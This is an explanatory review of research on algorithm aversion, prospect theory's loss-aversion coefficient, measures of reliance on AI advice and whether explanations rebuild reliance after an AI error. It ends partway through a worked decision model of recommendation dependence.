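# Does loss aversion after an AI error predict whether explanations rebuild users' reliance?

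## What do loss aversion, reliance and explanation mean?

Doctors, judges, lenders and forecasters now make many decisions with a computer's recommendations. People often stop following such an aid after they see it make a mistake. Researchers call it *algorithm aversion* when people choose a human's forecast, or their own, over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is more accurate. Designers often respond by adding explanations, hoping that users who understand the advice will follow it again. One account of why users stop following an aid, and which of them start again, draws on *loss aversion*, the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

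Suppose an emergency department doctor reads wrist X-rays with the help of an AI aid and has followed its advice for some weeks. Then the aid marks an X-ray as clear, she agrees and sends the patient home, and the patient comes back two days later with a fracture that was visible on the X-ray. With the next patient, the aid reports a probable fracture and also shows an explanation: a shaded patch over the bone and a sentence about a break in its outline. She relies on the aid if she follows this advice, but whether she should follow it depends on whether the aid is right about this wrist.

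The loss-aversion hypothesis about her behaviour is a chain of three claims:

1. She feels the missed fracture as a loss.
2. The size of that feeling governs how far her reliance on the aid falls.
3. The size of that feeling also governs how far the explanation restores her reliance.

Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. She may feel the miss keenly but keep following the aid because no radiologist is on shift at three in the morning. Her reliance may also fall because she has learned that the aid misses fractures, which a person with no loss aversion would learn too. The third claim matters most to a designer, who wants to know in advance which users an explanation could win back. It doesn't specify a direction, since a strong feeling of loss could make a user harder to win back or leave more reliance to recover.

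### The value function

Loss aversion is one part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as a description of how people choose between gambles. The formula that most later work uses comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*:

```
v(x) = x^α          if x ≥ 0
v(x) = −λ(−x)^β     if x < 0
```

Here x is a change from a reference point, v(x) is how much that change matters to the person, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, which measures how heavily losses weigh relative to gains. When λ = 1, there is no loss aversion.

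Suppose a person has λ = 2 and, for simplicity, α = β = 1. A fair coin flip that wins or loses $10 is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −5 to them, so they turn it down even though its average payoff is zero. They would need a possible gain of at least $20 to risk losing $10. Tversky and Kahneman found roughly this ratio in their volunteers, who accepted even-chance bets only when the possible gain was about twice the possible loss.

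The model contains four ideas, and people sometimes use "loss aversion" to mean any of them. The most basic is reference dependence: people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point instead of as final states. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, write the reference point r into the formula, so that an outcome o above r is worth (o − r)^α and one below it is worth −λ(r − o)^β. Moving r can turn the same outcome from a gain into a loss, and a user of advice has more than one plausible reference point. Strictly, loss aversion is only λ, which creates a kink in the curve at r.

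The exponents represent diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further unit away from the reference point matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman's median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses. With that exponent, a gain of $10 has a value of about 7.6, and a second $10 adds only about 6.4. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, and the average patterns are consistent with diminishing sensitivity.

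Probability weighting is also distinct from loss aversion. People choosing between gambles act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and moderate or large ones smaller. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the gain in a fair coin flip gets a weight of about 0.42 and the loss about 0.45, while a 5% chance of a loss gets about 0.11. If the doctor treats a 5% miss rate as though it were 11%, she may avoid a good aid even if she is not loss averse (λ = 1), and an observer who sees only that she avoids it could easily attribute this to loss aversion.

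### How large is loss aversion?

Tversky and Kahneman put the median λ at 2.25. This number became a standard, although it came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford whose pay did not depend on their choices. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest check, covering 607 estimates from 150 articles. The raw estimates have a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, and about 94% are above 1. The average is between 1.8 and 2.1 after adjusting for papers that contribute several estimates. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), reports an average of 1.955.

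Meta-analyses of narrower sets of studies give smaller estimates of λ. An earlier meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and another re-estimated λ from the raw data of 17 articles and found 1.31.

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, went further and argued that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. In Scientific American's *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal wrote that price increases do not affect consumers more than price cuts, and that messages about potential losses are no more persuasive than messages about potential gains. On this view, the effect of a loss depends on context, and people have no general loss aversion for an AI error to trigger.

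Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) replied in *Moderating Loss Aversion* with data on 17,720 people. They offered coin flips with a fixed prize and a rising loss, and calculated each person's λ by dividing the prize by the smallest loss the person refused. In four surveys of American households the median λ was 2.0, and it was also 2 among people with more than a million dollars, for whom a $100 loss is trivial. Among 360 European car buyers, who considered a €6 prize, the mean λ was only 1.12. Older people were more loss averse. People who knew more about a subject were less loss averse about that subject. For example, car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy showed less loss aversion over fuel economy but not over comfort.

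Those lists of bets can inflate λ, however. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, showed that when the prize is $100 and the losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100, a person who answers at random gets an average λ of 3.47. They reproduced the earlier results with the original lists, then spread the losses evenly above and below the prize and shuffled the order. The mean λ dropped to 0.92 for a $6 prize, and was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses averaging $100. By contrast, λ in the experiments in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* was between 1.25 and 1.45 overall and only slightly lower at small stakes. Both sets of results are well below 2.25.

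Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses money on average. In a representative American sample 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Across surveys of 3,000 people, about half the population was loss *tolerant*, with λ below 1. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. This seems to conflict with Mrkva and colleagues' finding that educated people had lower λ, though education and cognitive ability are different things.

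An average of about 2 is therefore a fair summary of the published estimates but a poor guess for a small-stakes online task. The average hardly matters for the third claim in the chain, which requires lasting differences between people. If every doctor had a λ of exactly 2, λ could not predict which of them would return to the aid. Chapman and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, because their individual measures of loss aversion were as stable over time as comparable measures of risk aversion.

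It also assumes that a λ measured with coin flips applies to missed fractures, and the evidence for that is mixed. Mrkva and colleagues' coin-flip measure correlated at about 0.5 with two measures based on buying and selling prices. Zeif and Yechiam used symmetric bets and found only a weak correlation of that kind.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is what a user does with advice: how often, or how far, the decision follows it. Where the decision is a number, experimenters commonly ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. They then compute

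```
weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)
```

Suppose that after the aid's miss, the doctor first puts the chance of a fracture at 40%, the aid gives 80%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the aid's figure. If she would have settled on 70% before the miss, her weight of advice was 0.75 then. An explanation that moves her to 60%, a weight of 0.5, reverses half of the drop. Recovery here means the return of reliance towards its level before the error. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change in the final estimate can change the result greatly. It also requires a first estimate, which a busy doctor may never make.

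For yes-or-no decisions, the usual counterpart is the switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user's final answer matches the aid's. That rate alone can mislead. For example, two doctors might each disagree with the aid on 40 films, 30 of which the aid gets right. Both switch on 20 films, so their switching rates are identical. The first switches only when the aid is right and ends up correct on 30 of the 40 films. The second switches on 10 films where the aid is right and all 10 where it is wrong, and ends up correct on 10. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a useful study counts cases of right and wrong advice separately. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

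In some experiments, participants choose a forecaster only once. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024), participants earned money at a tedious coding task and then chose between a robo-adviser and a human expert for an investment decision. One group held €5 and could lose €3, with a probability of 30% under the robo-adviser and 40% under the expert. The other group held €2 and could win €3, with a probability of 70% under the robo-adviser and 60% under the expert. Both groups would end up with an average of €4.10 under the robo-adviser and €3.80 under the expert. Describing or paying the same outcomes as losses from an endowment instead of as gains is called *loss framing*.

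Framing a choice as a loss does not measure loss aversion, as this design shows. If the first group takes the €5 as its reference point, both options contain only a possible loss of €3, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and the robo-adviser is the better option whatever λ is. A high λ can at most increase the robo-adviser's advantage. Brown and colleagues point out that λ cancels when every outcome is a loss, and that only bets mixing gains with losses can identify it. To show whether reliance recovers, the experimenter would also have to offer the choice again after the error and once more after the explanation.

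Trust is what a user reports or believes about the advisor, so ratings of trust do not replace any of these measures. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on good expectations of the other party, whereas reliance may rest only on an observed regularity. A user can have either without the other. The doctor may distrust the aid but follow it because forty people are in the waiting room, or rate it highly but overrule it because she would be held responsible for a mistake. An explanation may raise her trust rating from 4 to 6 out of 7 without changing how she reads the next film.

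Irlenbusch argues that we can tell little about whether someone's use of a system is sensible until we compare it with evidence of how good the system is. This is a problem for case-by-case scoring. A doctor who knows that the aid is right nine times in ten, but can't tell which cases it gets wrong, will sometimes follow wrong advice for good reasons, and the scoring will still count this as overreliance.

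### Decision explanations and error explanations

A decision explanation is information about why the AI gave a particular piece of advice, or about how it works in general. The doctor could see several kinds. Feature contributions show which parts of the input raised or lowered the result. On an X-ray this is typically a shaded patch, and for a risk score it might be a list in which the patient's age adds twelve points and a recent fall adds nine. Explanation by example shows the film beside earlier films with known diagnoses. A stated confidence, such as "80%", gives no reasons, but it can help her decide when to defer if about 80% of the films marked 80% do show fractures. A written rationale gives reasons in sentences, which can be fluent and persuasive without describing the computation that produced the advice.

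An error explanation is an account, given after a mistake, of why the AI was wrong. Suppose the doctor learns that the aid missed the earlier fracture because the film was underexposed. She can then doubt the aid only on underexposed films and keep using it for the rest. If she learns instead that the aid is poor at detecting fractures of one small wrist bone, she should rely on it less for that bone than she did before the miss, and an explanation that restored her earlier reliance would do harm. Both cases fit Irlenbusch's general condition for useful transparency, which is that information improves reliance when it helps people tell where a system is dependable and where it is not.

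The shaded patch on the doctor's screen concerns the new wrist and does not explain the earlier miss. She may follow the advice because the patch convinces her about this patient, even if her opinion of the aid has not improved since that morning. An experiment that offers only decision explanations after an error therefore does not show what effect explaining the error itself would have had.

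## Do people stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake?

Loss aversion can explain a fall in reliance after an error only if reliance does fall. The best-known evidence that it does comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In every study, people bet money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, and in four of them the researchers varied whether people had first seen the model make forecasts.

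### The original experiments

In Study 1, participants at a university laboratory played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They read the files of real past applicants, with test scores, essay quality, work experience and so on, and forecast how well each had done as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data, and told participants that it was sophisticated and the work of thoughtful analysts. The first stage gave four groups different experience:

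- The control group saw no forecasts at all.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after each one.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true answer.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw their own figure, the model's figure and the true answer side by side.

Nobody earned money for accuracy in this stage. Everyone then moved on to ten more applicants, where each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten.

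*An example data analysis* reproduces Study 1 from the raw data. In the control group, 59 of 91 people (65%) chose the model, as did 57 of 90 (63%) in the human group. Only 23 of 90 (26%) chose it in the model group, and 21 of 90 (23%) in the model-and-human group. Seeing the model's forecasts reduced the share of people who chose it by about 40 percentage points, while seeing one's own forecasts made almost no difference. Avoiding the model was a mistake, since its forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

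In Study 2 everybody saw both forecasters, and Dietvorst and colleagues varied the payment. Some people earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles, others $1 for each within 20, and the rest up to $10 depending on their average error. People were averse to the model under all three rules, most strongly under the 20-percentile rule. This easier target raised their confidence in their own forecasts (3.20 out of 5, against 2.67 under the other rules) but left their confidence in the model about the same. Users' reliance on a model can evidently fall even when their confidence in it barely changes.

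Studies 3a and 3b took place online and used a different task, ranking US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing airline passengers. People saw or made ten practice forecasts and then bet on a single forecast, which paid $1 if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 used the MBA task again, but the human forecaster was now a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

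| Study | Task | People | Average first-stage error, model / human | Confidence in the model (1–5), control / model group | Correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA, own forecasts | 361 | 23.1 / 26.7 percentiles | 3.04 / 2.49 | 0.38 |
| 2 | MBA, own forecasts | 206 | 22.6 / 29.1 percentiles | no control group | no control group |
| 3a | Airlines, own forecasts | 410 | 4.3 / 8.5 ranks | 3.40 / 3.34 | 0.12 |
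| 3b | Airlines, own forecasts | 1,036 | 4.4 / 8.3 ranks | 3.75 / 3.34 | 0.15 |
| 4 | MBA, a stranger's forecasts | 354 | 23.1 / 26.7 percentiles | 3.30 / 2.86 | 0.23 |

The last column converts the paper's chi-squared statistics into correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. It compares the model-and-human group with the people who never saw the model perform.

Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people (83%) in the model-and-human groups saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform.

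Confidence in the model also fell, as the table shows, whereas watching the human forecaster significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Dietvorst and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on choice passed through confidence. In all four studies with a control group, lower confidence in the model accounted for a significant part of the effect, and confidence in the human accounted for no detectable part. But most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform, so confidence did not fully explain their choices.

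The mediation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants rated their confidence in the model only after choosing whether to bet on it. Those who had just bet against it had a reason to report low confidence in it.

Participants thought that the human forecaster was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and that the model was better at weighing information consistently. An error might therefore count more against the model, because people may expect the human to correct it and the model to repeat it.

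### How far the result goes

The effect was much smaller in the airline task, where the human made almost twice as much error as the model, than in Study 1, where the two were close. In Study 3a it was not significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues report that similar studies run before Study 3a had also given weaker results, so they repeated Study 3a with two and a half times as many people. The repeat, Study 3b, found a significant effect among people who had seen the model outperform the human (p = 0.002), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the effect was modest. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it make mistakes still chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform.

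The design also differs from the case of a doctor whose aid misses a fracture. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, nearly all of them wrong by some amount, rather than a single failure after a period of success. In the MBA task, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had watched it guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, based on the $1.78 out of a possible $10 that the model would have earned. The fall in confidence was therefore partly a correction, though people who had watched the model still overestimated it.

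That correction can't explain everything. People in the model group had seen the model's errors but not their own, and on average they rated their own chance of a close forecast (33%) above the model's (28%), so betting on themselves was consistent with their estimates. People in the model-and-human group rated the model's chance (37%) above their own (32%), yet 69 of the 90 bet on themselves. These are averages of guesses made after the choice, so many people may have ranked the forecasters the other way. Still, something besides expected accuracy may have influenced the bets.

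The participants had not relied on the model when it erred, and no money depended on the forecasts they watched. This matters for a theory about losses because, if they felt the model's errors as losses, those losses were not financial.

Each person chose only once whether to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues compared groups with different experience, so they did not observe anyone using the model, stopping and perhaps starting again. People also had to accept the model's figure as it was or not use it at all. The studies are evidence that watching an imperfect model lowers the share of people who will commit to it, but they did not test whether reliance recovers.

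### People often prefer algorithms at first

In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the paper therefore doesn't show that people distrust algorithms in general, although many later writers cite it as evidence that they do. Their own experiments tested whether people treat identical advice differently when it is credited to an algorithm or to other people. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after receiving the advice "163 pounds". The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the label credited an algorithm and 0.30 when it credited other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues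 call this preference *algorithm appreciation*. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

In another experiment, they reran the control condition of Study 3a, in which people bet on a forecaster without seeing any performance. This time, 66% of participants chose the algorithm over their own forecast, and 88% chose it over another participant's. The original participants had been roughly indifferent between the algorithm and themselves, so this baseline varies from sample to sample even with the same materials. The gap between 66% and 88% suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that more people chose the model over a stranger than over themselves.

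The two sets of findings are compatible. People can favour an algorithm at first and then favour it less once they see its record. The more they rely on it at first, the further their reliance can fall.

Some researchers now use "algorithm aversion" more broadly, for any rejection of correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies that definition to the general public and to cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Rejection of correct advice occurred at a rate of about 45% in both groups and was more common than following incorrect advice. This is underreliance, but it is not a reaction to an error that the user has seen.

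### When the human's error is equally clear

*Algorithm Aversion* claims that people punish a model more than a human for the same mistake. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* tested when this happens by telling participants how large a forecaster's previous error had been. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. When participants learned that both had made the same error, they did not abandon the AI. The paper interprets this as people rationally updating their view of which forecaster was better.

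That seems to contradict the earlier studies, in which people saw the model do better and still bet against it. The results may differ because some comparisons were easier than others. A reported error is a single number, whereas the MBA participants had to judge from 15 scattered results which forecasts were closer, when the average misses were 23 and 27 percentiles. The weaker effect in the airline task, where the model's lead was obvious, fits this explanation, though that task also differed in its participants and payment.

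In these experiments, people turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they would have expected from a human, not merely because it performed worse than they had expected it to. If they were measuring losses from a reference point, as loss aversion assumes, that point was the performance they expected from a human. A designer who manages expectations of the AI might therefore be working on the wrong comparison.

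### One error, early or late

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested something closer to a single failure. Their 364 participants each played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and viewed 14 images with an AI classifier's verdicts. Most participants saw exactly one wrong verdict, always a false alarm about something harmless, while a comparison group saw none. The researchers varied whether the error was severe or mild and whether it came first, last or at a random point. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

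Trust averaged 3.03 after severe errors and 3.27 after mild ones. Timing alone made little difference, with averages of 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. The combination mattered more, since trust was 2.72 after a severe error on the last image and 3.35 after a mild one there. In the military setting, people who saw a late, severe error rated their trust 0.85 points lower than those who saw no error. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.55 points and not significant. But with 16 conditions, each group had only about 23 people, and the researchers applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so this result is weak evidence that the error didn't affect moderators' trust. The interaction between timing and severity also weakened (p = 0.08) when the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors.

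A late error may reduce trust more than an early one because people give more weight to recent events, or because no time is left for correct verdicts to restore trust. People who saw an early error then saw 13 correct verdicts, and some said these had changed their minds. One moderator's opinion "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". This hints that trust may recover without any explanation, but the researchers measured trust only once. Participants never decided whether to follow the classifier, so the effect of its errors on reliance is unknown.

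The effect of an error's timing may also depend on how people use the advice. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory study of early and late errors, found that timing had no significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions.

### More errors, less use

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the number of errors instead, and measured how much people would pay to use the tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The best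 strategy under this rule is to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant, and whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Seeing more errors leads people to use an algorithm less, and this effect extends to generative AI.

The drop was small, however. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, depending on the group. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents across the groups, while the tool's value fell by 20. People who had seen nine successes in ten undervalued the tool most, while those who had seen five in ten bid close to its value. People may have bid too little partly because they had to write the prompts and doubted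 their own ability. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show whether the first error has a larger effect than later ones, as diminishing sensitivity would suggest.

### Reliance from one trial to the next

Researchers have to follow the same people over repeated decisions to see reliance fall and return. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with conversational advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a large language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students answered the question again and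 then learned the correct answer.

Between the first and fourth conversations, the students' switching rate when they disagreed with the advisor changed as follows:

| Advisor's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Students did adjust in the right direction, but gradually, and overreliance was the more serious failure in this experiment. After three wrong answers in three conversations, about a third of the students who disagreed with the advisor still gave up a correct answer on its advice.

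In the fifth and last conversation, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 61% of students, up from 35%. For this conversation, Jones and colleagues had picked the questions students were least sure about. Students' confidence averaged 21% on these questions, compared with 91% on the earlier ones. People who are unsure are easier to persuade, whatever they think of the advisor, so the rise wasn't a recovery of trust.

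Students favored a reliable assistant over an unreliable one only when they learned the correct answers. With that feedback, they sided with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Users don't rely less on an assistant because of an error they never discover, so the emergency doctor's reliance falls only if the patient with the missed fracture comes back or someone else tells her about the error.

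Another of Jones and colleagues' experiments compared language models with human advisors. Students followed the models more often (83% against 65%), and a good track record increased their reliance on the models more than on the humans. This agrees with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people draw stronger conclusions from a machine's record than from a person's, although students here still relied more on the machine overall. In the first experiment, by contrast, the instructions did not tell students that their advisor was an AI, so the figures in the table may partly reflect how people treat any advisor.

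*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* also describes people continuing to adjust their trust. Its computational model of choices in a deepfake detection task suggests that people's willingness to agree with the AI changed with how capable they expected it to be.

### Recovery without an explanation

A German experiment comes closest to testing whether reliance returns without explanations. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to classify 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by a hidden rule, and others judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated. The advice was correct about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over three blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72. All participants had classified the same images alone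 in an earlier session, so the researchers knew how well each person did without help.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a signal detection score for how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 is guessing. The average was about 2.0 before the bad phase, fell to 1.3 to 1.4 during it, and returned to 2.0 afterwards. The same people had averaged 0.95 without the advice, so they were clearly using the advice again at the end.

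The scores would have fallen and recovered in much the same way even if reliance had never changed, because someone who follows advice at a constant rate does worse when the advice gets worse and better when it improves. Peters and Scharlau conclude that use of the advice seems to have stayed stable. Over the whole experiment, people's answers agreed with correct advice 86% of the time and with incorrect advice 45% of the time, but they did not publish these rates by phase. The more direct sign of recovery is that people's self-reported use of the advice returned to its initial level after the bad phase.

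Trust seems to have changed differently, but the paper reports the change inconsistently. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. According to the results, discussion and conclusion, trust fell and distrust rose, and neither returned to its starting level once the advice improved. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, says that participants noticed the growing number of errors and reacted to them, which makes the abstract's version less plausible. However, the signs of the coefficients in the paper's tables, read with the weights printed alongside, support the abstract's version. Trust more likely fell, but this study is weak evidence for any claim that depends on the direction of the change.

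If trust did fall and stay down, people kept benefiting from an AI they said they trusted less. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would then see a problem to fix, and might credit an explanation with restoring use that had never dropped or had already recovered. To show that an explanation rebuilds reliance, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same errors and the same good advice afterwards but gets no explanation.

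## What does loss aversion predict after an error?

Prospect theory makes no prediction about a user who has seen an AI err until someone specifies the reference point. At least three are plausible, and they lead to different predictions:

- If people compare outcomes with a perfect answer, λ has no effect on which advisor they choose.
- If they compare outcomes with what the AI's recommendation would have brought, a higher λ makes them follow the AI more.
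- If they compare outcomes with what their own first judgement would have brought, a higher λ makes them follow the AI less.

### Comparing with a perfect answer

When the reference point is a perfect forecast, every error is a loss and no forecast can be a gain. Under the value function, an error of size e has value −λe^β, where λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. Because every outcome is a loss, λ scales them all equally and cancels from the choice between the human and the algorithm. Only the exponent β, which sets the curvature, can affect that choice.

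Suppose a human forecaster is equally likely to be exactly right or off by 16, while an algorithm is always off by 6. The algorithm's average error is 6 and the human's is 8. But if β is ½, the loss a person feels from an error grows with the error's square root. The average felt loss is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 for the human and √6 ≈ 2.45 for the algorithm, so the person prefers the human. Doubling λ doubles both felt losses, so the person still prefers the human, but more strongly. That could matter if the algorithm also saved time or money.

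The human comes out ahead in this example only if β is below about 0.71, which is quite a lot of curvature. With the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman found for money, the loss is 5.7 for the human and 4.8 for the algorithm. Diminishing sensitivity can therefore explain a preference like this one only if it is stronger for forecasting errors than for money.

In nine studies with 4,820 people, published as *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), Dietvorst and Bharti found that each further unit of error mattered less to people than the one before. People also chose the forecaster that seemed more likely to give a near-perfect answer, and preferred the more variable forecaster when all else was equal. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants in one experiment would pay more to upgrade to a model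 with better odds of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

Other experiments varied how predictable the task was. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, any forecaster, including the algorithm, became less likely to make a perfect forecast, but participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

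*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies. In one, about 250 people imagined predicting that a flower would have five spotted petals and rated how happy they would be with each possible result on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 2.30 points lower when the prediction was off by one petal than when it was exactly right, and each additional petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95 points. When people rated how a man would feel about a bet on a die roll, the first step lowered the rating by 5.25 points, and no other step exceeded 0.20.

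People's own forecasts follow the same pattern. In another study, participants saw a record of 35 flowers and predicted how many spotted petals the next one would have. Guessing four would have minimised the average error, but 68% guessed five, the most common number, or very close to it. In two similar studies, people who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to guess the most common outcome, so confusion probably doesn't explain the pattern.

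Participants also watched two models perform and then chose one for a paid forecast. One model was exactly right in six of nine trials and off by 3, 7 and 11 in the others. The other was never exactly right, but its squared errors were smaller, which the payment rule rewarded. The second model would have earned about $1.07 on average, against $1.01 for the first, yet 87% chose the first. But people did not care only about perfection. When one model was always off by one and the other was right twice in ten trials and off by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% chose the model that was always off by one.

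In the study most like the original algorithm-aversion experiments, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine" from three inputs. After each of 20 practice forecasts, they saw the model's forecast and the right answer. They then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine a bonus of $1, less 10 cents for each unit of error. For half the participants, the model was always off by one, and 36% of them chose it. For the rest, it was equally likely to be exactly right or off by two, and 51% chose it. Both versions had the same average error and would have earned 90 cents on average, so the difference of 15 percentage points came from the pattern of errors.

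Still, about half of the participants rejected even the more popular version. Their own forecasts were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 people did better than the model in practice. Unless their sensitivity to error diminished very sharply, something else must have made many of them prefer their own forecasts. In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion*, most people who had seen both their own and the model's performance also bet on themselves, even though on average they gave the model better odds of coming within 5 percentiles. If they wanted the forecaster more likely to be nearly perfect, they should have chosen the model, unless they defined "nearly perfect" more strictly than within 5 percentiles.

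This account suggests that a user who expects exact answers may react strongly to the first small error, and only a little more strongly if the error is large. An explanation should then help most if it persuades the user that the AI has a good chance of being exactly right next time, and less if it promises that errors will be small. Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning system, because it can improve, is more likely to be nearly perfect than a fixed algorithm with the same record, but had not tested this.

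None of these predictions depends on λ, so measuring users' loss aversion would not show which of them an explanation could win back. Curvature would not show this either when the decision is yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, because all errors are then the same size. A user who compared outcomes with a perfect answer would choose whichever advisor was wrong less often.

### Comparing with the AI's recommendation

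Someone who has followed an AI's recommendations for weeks may treat them as the default and any departure as a choice they must justify. A formal model of this behaviour, which its designers call recommendation dependence, shows how loss aversion would then affect reliance.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to test a patient for a serious illness. A needless test counts as a loss of 1, a missed illness as a loss of 4, and a correct decision as no loss. Let p be her estimate of the probability of illness, given everything she knows, including the AI's advice. Testing has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the test is needless if the patient is healthy. Not testing has an expected loss of 4p. Without loss aversion, she should test when p is above 0.20.

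Now suppose the AI recommends testing, and she compares each outcome with the one she would get by following that advice. If she tests, the outcome always equals her reference point, so she has no gain or loss. If she overrules the AI by skipping the test and the patient is healthy, she gains 1, the cost of the test. If the patient is ill, she loses 4, which loss aversion raises to 4λ. She skips the test only when the expected gain, 1 − p, exceeds the expected loss, 4λp.

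If the AI recommends *not* testing, a needless test becomes a loss of λ and catching an illness becomes a gain of 4. She tests only when 4p is larger than λ(1 − p). Her two rules are therefore:

```
AI recommends testing:      test if p > 1 / (1 + 4λ)
AI recommends not testing:  test if p > λ / (λ + 4)
```

The following table gives the probability of illness above which she tests.

| λ | Reference point: testing | Reference point: not testing |
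|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

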